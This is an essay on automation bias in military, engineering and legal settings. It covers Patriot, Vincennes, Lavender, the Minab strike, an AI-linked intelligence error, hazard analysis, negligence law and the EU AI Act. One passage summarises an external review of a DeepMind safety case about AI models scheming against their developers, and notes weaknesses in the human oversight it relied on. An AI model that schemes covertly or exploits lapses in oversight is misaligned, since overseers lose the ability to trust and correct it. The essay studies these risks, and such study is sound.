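Hawley warned the army in 1992 about relying on automatic mode, after crews reported near misses with friendly aircraft during the 1991 Gulf War. He recalls that a member of the army's investigating team read the old paper and said it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. This is Hawley's own account, but the test results support his claim that the danger was known. The army had instead reduced crews' experience and training after the 1991 war.

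Some of this happened gradually. Hawley's 2007 report describes how the operator's job changed "by degrees" from controlling the system to supervising it, while training still emphasised set drills. In a 2003 briefing, the army admitted that crews had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills needed to track aircraft had "atrophied", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Bainbridge had predicted such a loss of skill twenty years earlier.

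The army also chose to rely more on automation. When it introduced Patriot in the 1980s, its guidance was not to use automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues note that by 2002 official guidance made automatic engagement the default. Even in semi-automatic mode, an operator trained to trust the system might authorise whatever it recommended. The general who commissioned Hawley's assessment described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

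Ding blames the way the military buys software. Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, largely finished each version before operators tested it, by which point changes were slow and expensive. Ding gives an earlier example from 1991, when a Patriot failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 soldiers in Saudi Arabia. The cause was a timing error that grew the longer the Patriot's computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without a restart.

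Late testing helps explain why Patriot's faults remained in the software, but not why the army left them out of training, since instructors can teach crews about a known fault without changing any code.

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force stopped Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and gave them practice with incidents like those of 2003. But mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still common during a 2006 test of new software. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when crews met situations they had not practised.

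### The Vincennes and correct data

Leaving more decisions to people does not guarantee better decisions. On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's air-defence system, Aegis, has automatic functions much like Patriot's, but Kahn and colleagues point out that the navy trained its crews to make more of the decisions themselves.

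The airliner was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor, and Aegis supplied correct data about it, but the crew reported a fighter descending towards them at high speed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the official inquiry concluded that stress from a clash with Iranian patrol boats, along with "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data", might have played a major role. The crew also had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi jet had hit another US ship, the Stark, a year earlier, and intelligence had warned of an Iranian assault that weekend.

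Ding puts more weight on the displays. Aegis showed the aircraft's altitude but did not directly show whether it was climbing or descending. Operators had to work that out by comparing readings taken at different times, in the roughly four minutes between the aircraft's appearance and the decision to fire. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on ships with earlier versions of the system, had argued with his manager in the 1970s that it should display the rate of climb.

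Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have received the Navy aircraft's data, including its falling height. This would partly clear the crew of misreading. Alternatively, someone may have read the shrinking distance to the airliner as its height.

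None of these explanations fits automation bias, since following Aegis's data on the airliner would have helped the crew. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of bias against automation, but the evidence shows only that the crew failed to take in the correct data, not that they distrusted it.

In August 1988, the Secretary of Defense approved the findings of the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). In the attached memorandum, he also said that one administrative censure should be withdrawn.

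### Who relies too much on AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied who tends to trust a system too much and who fails to use what it tells them. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a national security scenario, with advice from an AI or a human. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to discount its advice. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI, then levelled off among those who knew the most.

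The result suggests that a short introduction to AI could make matters worse, by giving people confidence without an understanding of how the system fails. But the study did not assign knowledge of AI at random, and people who know a lot about AI may also be better educated or more careful. Members of the public answering a survey also face none of the danger, noise or fatigue of a missile crew in combat.

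A follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. The military group had better calibrated views of AI and was less prone to automation bias. The researchers describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and argue that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce the risk.

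Military training can also increase automation bias, as it did among the Patriot crews, whom the army had taught to trust the system. The crews had also worked in an organisation with years of apparent success, a condition that a survey experiment cannot reproduce. The researchers acknowledge that decisions by senior commanders can lead to harm even if the operator shows no automation bias.

### Israel's Lavender system

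The role of senior commanders is central to the dispute over Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used to identify Hamas targets early in the Gaza war. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a report by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that army personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's suggestions, despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Some analysts reportedly spent only a few seconds on each target.

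These claims come from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, and the army denies the most important claim. In a response *The Guardian* published in April 2024, the army said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

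The two accounts conflict over what Lavender is, but less clearly over how officers used it. A rule requiring independent examination does not show that anyone followed it, just as the Washington metro's bulletins about testing track circuits did not show that technicians did the tests. Records of how long each officer spent on a target, and which intelligence they opened, would be much better evidence than either side's statements.

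If the reported error rate is right, the harm was easy to foresee. An officer who approves 100 names without checking will approve about ten wrong ones. Commanders who knew the rate could have predicted roughly how many people their forces would attack by mistake, though not which ones.

Some scholars have called this automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues disagree, arguing that if analysts had no time to verify a name, the resulting deaths count as wrongful use or malicious misuse. Their argument depends on who set the pace of approvals. If commanders demanded approval within seconds, the policy is mainly at fault. If officers could have taken ten minutes but chose not to because they trusted the list, automation bias is a reasonable description. Both explanations could be true if commanders set that pace because they too trusted the system too much.

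### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab. Keating puts the death toll at more than 150 people, mostly children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives the number of children killed as about 120. If both figures are right, about 30 or more adults also died.

Press reports, citing US officials, blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, according to Newsweek. Outdated intelligence is the best supported of the three explanations, and Keating also considers it likely. Without the findings, outsiders cannot tell what the warnings said or who received them.

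The role of the Maven Smart System, an AI command-and-control system made by Palantir, is in dispute. Maven helped US forces strike about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but that does not show that it selected the school or that anyone trusted it too much. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Palantir has an interest in saying so, but the claim could be correct in a narrow sense if the software worked as designed on an outdated record.

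Maven reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but officers could have had longer to check each one, since several teams can work at once and planners can prepare the first day's targets well in advance. If planners did prepare these targets in advance, they had far more time than a Patriot crew, and haste on the day would be a weak excuse for using an old record. The number of targets may still have limited how closely anyone checked each one during that preparation.

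Keating reports that Palantir later upgraded the system to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This could catch an outdated record if newer information is available to compare it with, but checking the same record twice will produce the same error. A simpler safeguard would be to show the date of the latest evidence beside each target and require a new image once that evidence is older than a set limit.

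### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026 CNN reported that US forces had come close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) says an analyst had used an AI chatbot, which wrongly identified the ship's cargo as components for nuclear weapons. CNN cited four anonymous sources, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

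Two of the four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and the other two said military aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

Keating says the incident appears to be a textbook example of automation bias, but notes that CNN's report does not explain exactly how the analyst used AI. The analyst might have ignored shipping records that contradicted the chatbot, or might have had nothing to compare its answer with. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment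 and harder to see where the data came from.

An analyst at special operations command discovered the problem before the boarding, which shows that a second person can catch an AI's mistake if they check where a report came from. But the report had already travelled far by then. Intelligence reports pass through many hands, and commanders who receive one may not know that a chatbot produced its central claim, so they could be overrelying on AI without knowing they are using it.

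The military could foresee mistakes of this kind. It was giving three million personnel access to AI models, and US officials told CNN that different parts of the government were using different tools under different safety standards. If reports had been required to label claims produced by AI, each reader would have known which claim to check first.

### Evidence that would settle the recent cases

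To call any of these cases automation bias, investigators would need to know what the machine showed, what contrary evidence the person could reach, and how much time and freedom that person had to use it. The answers would point to different causes:

| Case | Automation bias if | Another cause if |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender | Officers had time to consult intelligence that contradicted a name, but approved it anyway | Commanders set a pace that prevented checks (policy) |
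| Minab | People who approved the target had newer images or a warning available, but followed the target list | Every source they could reach was equally old (stale data), or they had no time to look (haste) |
| Chinese ship | The analyst could have consulted records that contradicted the chatbot, but did not or dismissed them | No such records were available, or superiors demanded an answer too soon to check (haste) |

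These causes can overlap. A planner may trust a target list too much partly because she does not know how old its information is. Investigators could still separate the causes to some extent by asking what would have happened if she had only had an extra hour to check, or had only seen a newer photograph.

### The duty to verify a target

The law of war focuses on whether people took enough care, whatever the psychological cause of their mistake. Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. If they are unsure whether a school is being used for military purposes, the protocol requires them to presume that it is not.

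The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers the duty to verify part of customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. The duty protects civilians, so it would apply to an airliner or a school but not to an army's own aircraft. It may not apply to a boarding either, unless the boarding involves an attack.

States generally understand "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A ship's crew with four minutes to identify an approaching aircraft can do less than a team preparing a target list over several weeks. The duty covers planners as well as the officer who gives final approval, so neither can assume that someone else has checked or will check an old record on the list.

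Reviewers can satisfy a requirement for human involvement by routinely approving targets without verifying them. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets, of which 20 are wrong. If reviewers catch only 5% of the wrong ones, about the rate at which software testers refused a dangerous command late in a session, they will remove one and approve 19. Targeting officers may do much better than software testers because they know that lives depend on their decisions, but armies have published little evidence on whether they do.

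Even a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of these targets, so the problem would barely show in the approval rate. An army could plant false targets in exercises, much as Mitchell and colleagues propose for users of AI agents, and count how many the reviewers reject. An army that has found that its reviewers miss most false targets can hardly treat their approval as verification.

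## Foreseeability in safety engineering and in law

Engineers try to foresee harm before anyone uses a machine, and courts decide after an accident who should have foreseen it. Both have to judge how reliably a person will check a machine that is usually right. If they expect too much of that person, engineers will underestimate the danger, and courts may blame an operator for a lapse that almost anyone would have made.

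### How a hazard analysis credits a human check

A hazard analysis lists the ways a system could cause harm, usually with an estimate of how often each could happen. The analyst then identifies barriers that could stop a failure from becoming an accident, such as a relief valve, an automatic shutdown or an operator watching a screen, and assumes that each will stop a certain share of failures. In the process industries, analysts often assume that a trained operator with a clear alarm and enough time will deal with nine failures in ten.

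Let N be the number of operations, f the share on which the machine fails, and c the share of failures that the operator catches. Then:

missed failures = N × f × (1 − c)

Suppose a machine fails on 100 of 100,000 operations. The operator catches 90% of the failures at first, but a few years later she checks less often and catches only 30%.

| | Machine failures | Caught | Missed | Missed, according to the paperwork |
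|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| After drift | 100 | 30 | 70 | 10 |

Missed failures have risen sevenfold, although the machine is no worse. The analyst's estimate was correct when she made it but is now out of date.

Improving the machine may not solve the problem. If engineers halve its failures from 100 to 50, but the operator responds by catching 30% of them instead of 90%, she misses 35 failures instead of 10. At that lower catch rate, the machine would have to fail about one-seventh as often as it did originally for her to miss no more than before.

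The estimate can also be wrong from the start if the analyst wrongly treats two checks as independent. Two people who each catch 90% of failures should together miss only one in 100 if their lapses are independent. If both rely on the same screen, they may miss mostly the same failures. In Skitka's flight simulator study, two-person crews made errors as often as people working alone.

A similar problem arises in safety cases for AI, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines one in which Google DeepMind argued that an AI model lacked the ability to scheme, or covertly pursue aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers objected that the argument relied on human oversight without adequately specifying it. They also noted that AI can produce more output than people can realistically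 review, and that automation bias and alert fatigue are predictable. The safety case therefore needed evidence of how well the overseers would perform, although the objection does not show that oversight would fail.

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) points out that a record that a person accepted a piece of work does not establish that the work is correct.

### Why the lapse stays invisible

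Most missed failures do no harm, so an organisation can have a clean accident record even if its operators have largely stopped checking. Suppose that one missed failure in 50 causes an accident. An organisation whose operators miss 10 failures has an 82% chance of completing the 100,000 operations without an accident. If they miss 70, the chance is still 24%. The missed failures may not appear in the records either, because the person who should have reported them did not notice them.

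In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how an organisation came to accept warning signs before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing seven astronauts. Engineers had repeatedly found that hot gas was eroding rubber seals in the booster rockets, damage the design did not allow for. They analysed it, judged it tolerable and approved more flights. Each safe return made the next case of erosion seem more normal, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. In her account, managers mostly followed the rules, but their idea of an acceptable risk had changed.

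In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook described practical drift, in which daily work gradually moves away from written procedure. He studied the 1994 accident over northern Iraq in which two US fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters, killing 26 people. The helicopter crews, fighter pilots and airborne controllers had each adapted their routines to suit their own work. The helicopter crews, for example, used a transponder code meant for flights outside the no-fly zone. These adaptations caused little trouble until the groups needed one another to follow the written rules.

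Practical drift can prevent managers from learning that operators have stopped checking, since the written procedure has not changed. Normalisation of deviance can stop managers from worrying once they learn it. But organisations tolerate many oddities that never cause harm, and some shortcuts are safer than the official procedure. To show that people were wrong to accept a deviation, an investigator needs to rely on evidence those people had before the accident.

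*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, describes another pressure on human checks. A person may begin by approving each of a machine's actions, then only monitor them, and finally just receive a summary. Complacency is one cause of this shift, and speed is another. When software can repair a flaw in seconds, waiting for human approval slows the repair, so the organisation has a reason to remove the approval step. Managers make that decision deliberately and can update the hazard analysis when they do, whereas complacency develops gradually, without a decision to prompt an update.

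Managers could detect this decline with planted failures, like those that Mitchell and colleagues propose for users of AI agents. An operator who normally catches 90% of failures has a 93% chance of catching at least eight out of ten. If she catches only 30%, the chance is less than 0.2%. Ten tests would therefore usually reveal a decline as large as the one in the example, whereas ten real failures would take about 10,000 operations to occur.

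### When AI drafts the hazard analysis

Safety engineers have begun to use language models to list hazards. If a model omits a hazard and the engineer does not think of it either, nobody will provide a barrier against it.

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that reading the AI's list first can make an engineer less likely to notice what is missing. The list may shape her idea of what counts as a hazard, and she may spend most of her time checking it. She may also doubt a hazard that the AI did not mention, and her managers may give her less time because the AI produced a draft so quickly. In simplified form, Siddique's model is:

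share of hazards found = a + (1 − a) × r × h

Here a is the share of hazards the AI finds, h is the share the engineer finds working alone, and r is the fraction of her usual ability she keeps while reviewing the AI's list. In Siddique's example, a is 65% and h is 85%. The four effects multiply to reduce r to about 0.1, so the engineer and AI together find only 68% of hazards. If she makes her own list first and then asks the AI for additions, they find about 90%.

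The result is theoretical, and Siddique acknowledges that the values are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. It depends heavily on r. With the same a and h, starting with the AI's list does worse than the engineer alone only if r is below about 0.67. The model also assumes that the hazards the AI misses are no harder than others for an engineer to find.

In one study that Siddique cites, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 listed. In another, 64% of a language model's responses contained useful information. Both studies used older models and measured the quality of the AI's drafts rather than what engineers overlook after reading them. Siddique also cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. This is closer to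 the effect in the theory, but the participants were not safety engineers analysing hazards.

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes how an AI model given a specific task can omit a hazard it would otherwise report. The paper infers from research on automation bias that a clinician who trusts the AI is unlikely to notice the omission.

Siddique adds that a safety assessor cannot tell from a finished table whether engineers thought independently or merely edited an AI's draft. If engineers save their own lists before consulting the AI, the assessor can compare those lists with the finished table.

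### The negligence test

In a US negligence case, the injured person generally has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and thereby caused her harm. The harm must also be closely enough connected to the breach, which lawyers call proximate cause. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, explains that foreseeability plays a different part in duty, breach and proximate cause. The table applies this to a doctor who follows wrong advice from an AI:

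| Element | What must be foreseeable | In the doctor's case |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The person at risk | The patient |
| Breach | The risk | The AI may give wrong advice |
| Proximate cause | The kind of harm | Injury from the wrong treatment |

Courts usually do not require the exact sequence of events to be foreseeable, so whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how broadly they describe it. Almost any employer could foresee that an operator will one day miss a failure, but hardly anyone could foresee which one or when.

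A foreseeable risk does not by itself make someone negligent, because people cannot take every possible precaution. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the trade-off in 1947 as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Courts rarely calculate this with actual numbers, but the formula shows why an outdated hazard analysis matters. Suppose that each missed failure causes an average of $50,000 in harm, and that a $1 million programme of tests and retraining would restore the operator's catch rate from 30% to 90%. It would prevent 60 missed failures and $3 million in harm. A manager who relied on the old paperwork would think the operator was already catching 90% and see no benefit. A court would then have to decide whether a reasonable employer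 would have checked that figure.

An employer cannot necessarily excuse drift by showing that the whole industry drifted too. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Hand's court held the owners liable even though most tug owners did not provide radios, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

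### Defective products and foreseeable misuse

Product liability concerns whether a product was defective. Selbst divides defects into manufacturing errors, design faults and failures to warn. US courts use one of two tests to judge a design. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative existed and not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect.

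Makers generally have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. A warning helps but may not be enough if the maker could reasonably have removed the danger through design. Tesla's warnings to drivers, for example, did not prevent the verdict against it in the Benavides case.

US courts already apply similar reasoning to car crashes. A carmaker can be liable if a poor design makes crash injuries worse, because crashes are inevitable even though nobody buys a car to crash it. Selbst describes a proposal by the legal scholar Bryan Choi to extend this doctrine, called crashworthiness, to software failures. The doctrine could arguably cover lapses of attention too. A maker would then have to limit the harm that a predictable lapse could cause, but would not have to prevent every lapse.

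### When users cannot tell which advice is wrong

Selbst's main argument concerns AI tools that advise people, such as diagnostic software. These tools are useful partly because they find patterns that people cannot see. For the same reason, a user may be unable to tell a mistake from an unusually good recommendation. His example is AlphaGo, a program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. One of its moves was so strange that an expert thought it was an error, but it turned out to be excellent.

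A doctor can foresee that AI will sometimes be wrong and that wrong advice can injure a patient, so the harm is foreseeable by the usual legal tests. But she may have no way to know which recommendation is wrong. If it was reasonable to use the AI, a court can hold her liable for all of its errors or for none. Liability for all would be strict liability, which does not depend on fault, and Selbst thinks courts are unlikely to choose it. He concludes that AI errors are "functionally" unforeseeable to users, so injured patients could regularly lose negligence cases even if AI reduced the total number of injuries.

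This argument is strongest when the user has no independent way to check the AI. It is weaker for automation bias, which by definition occurs only when contrary evidence is available. A court could reasonably ask why a doctor gave up a correct diagnosis, as many participants in the Swedish eardrum experiment did. She might reply that the AI was usually right when it disagreed with her, and if so, deferring to it could have been reasonable. Selbst also accepts that users are responsible for rejecting obviously absurd advice.

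Selbst was writing about single-purpose tools, whose failures cause familiar kinds of harm. AI agents now carry out many different tasks, so developers may argue that a harm was unforeseeable because it happened in a new or obscure way. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) argues that accepting this defence would put responsibility in the wrong place. It proposes that courts use clear categories that favour injured people to decide whether a duty exists. Courts would still examine the facts closely when deciding breach and proximate cause, so that liability does not extend too far. MacKenzie (2025), a retired judge, is more confident in existing law, and argues in *AI Tort Liability* that the principles US courts have used for over a century can deal with harm from AI.

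### Blaming the nearest human

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system may take the blame for failures they had little control over. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct gauge of the water level, so they inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted. Early headlines blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe that led to the accident and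 had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. American news coverage focused on the pilots' mistakes, although the French investigators had also cited the crew's training and the feedback the aircraft gave them.

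In both accidents, the operators' actions contributed to the harm. Calling them a moral crumple zone is fair only if their share of the blame was larger than their share of the control. We also cannot tell from Elish's examples how often operators receive disproportionate blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame partly because they could not see the malfunction and partly because investigators had months to trace the fault before the accidents became public.

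Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, but argues that one can influence the other. In the Tempe case, only the test car's operator faced criminal charges, while the NTSB did not blame the controllers for the Fort Totten collision.

### Does drift excuse or incriminate?

An operator can argue that drift excuses her because, after months of correct readings, she could not see the harm coming.

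Selbst describes two ways courts could treat a driver who fails to take over from an automated car in time, or a doctor who ignores an alert after many useless ones. They could require exceptional attention from anyone who uses such a system, which would discourage people from using it. Or they could accept that reasonable care cannot demand more than an average person can do, which would leave more victims without compensation.

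Negligence law already holds people liable for some unavoidable lapses. Selbst cites the legal scholar Mark Grady, who pointed out that the law's "reasonable person" never forgets a precaution, although every real person sometimes does. That standard may be tolerable when lapses are rare, but they become normal when someone's job is to watch a machine that almost never fails. The law may then demand more attention than most people can sustain.

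The argument from drift is much weaker for an operator who knowingly skipped a required check. She may have been unable to predict the failure, but she knew she was skipping the check. The argument is strongest for an operator whose attention faded despite a real effort to watch, and weakest for one who signed for a reading she never took.

An operator's drifting attention can also count against employers and makers. Researchers have been describing the problem since Bainbridge's 1983 paper, so a company that depends on someone to catch rare failures can hardly claim that inattention was unimaginable. The company may also have been able to reduce the problem, since Kahn and colleagues argue that training, design and processes can reduce automation bias.

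A serious objection to this position is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event as more predictable once one knows that it happened. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked participants whether a city should take precautions against a flood. Three-quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precautions. Most of those who knew that a flood had occurred thought the city was negligent for not taking them. A jury that has just heard about a fatal lapse may likewise overestimate how clearly the research predicted it.

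The research also does not predict the same lapse in every setting. Air traffic controllers in the field study showed no cry-wolf effect, and nurses in Philadelphia quickly answered the few alarms that mattered. If a general expectation that people lapse were enough for liability, makers would be liable for every lapse by anyone supervising their machines, which would amount to strict liability.

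Courts can reduce the effect of hindsight by relying on evidence from before the accident, such as test results, complaints and near misses. Where no such evidence exists, they can ask whether a reasonable company would have measured how often its operators caught failures, given the cost of the test and the possible harm. Jurors who know about the accident may still exaggerate the value of testing, but they no longer have to guess whether someone should have predicted that particular lapse.

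Drift is a better defence for operators than for their employers, because an employer can test a sample of operators even if none of them has noticed a change in her own behaviour.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly mentions automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025) believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

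*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use of a system outside its intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or interaction with other systems. If the instructions tell a doctor to verify every AI diagnosis and she gradually stops doing so, her behaviour arguably fits this definition. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* notes that providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market, must anticipate such misuse.

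Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on that output. For some biometric identification systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

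These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment and education;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

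Systems on the market before the relevant date generally need to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, so the duty to verify targets comes from the law of war.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the explicit duty concerning automation bias falls only on providers. But deployers, the organisations that use the systems, control many of the causes of this bias, such as workload and training. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts could interpret this as also requiring deployers to make overseers aware of automation bias.

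Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since training about it did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may try to meet the duty just by adding a notice to the instructions. They read Article 14 as requiring measures that reduce automation bias, but acknowledge that people could then overcorrect and reject good advice.

Regulators may also struggle to enforce the duty. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests cannot easily check whether human oversight is effective. After an accident, one wrong decision rarely proves automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. If a court knew only that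 one of those errors had occurred, the probability that automation bias caused it would be slightly below half.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine records of the decision, including time stamps. If a doctor approved a complex diagnosis two seconds after opening it, she could hardly have verified it. A long delay would prove less, because she might have been doing something else.

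### The new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act regulates companies but does not provide compensation for people injured by AI. In February 2025, the European Commission withdrew from its work programme a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made compensation claims easier to prove. Injured people will instead depend largely on national law and the new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853. EU countries must apply its rules to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

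The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for certain kinds of harm caused by defective products, including software, whether or not they were negligent. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, which the directive's preamble says includes some misuse, such as a machine user losing concentration. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to argue that it could assume perfect attention, though the injured person must still show that the product was defective.

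*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* explains that the directive also provides for disclosure of evidence and lets courts presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm in some cases, such as when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

These rules could help an injured person obtain a manufacturer's tests of how often users catch the product's errors. They could also discourage manufacturers from running such tests, since a poor result would help the claimant. But a manufacturer that has never run them will have little evidence that users could supervise the product safely, which may make a presumption of defect harder to rebut.
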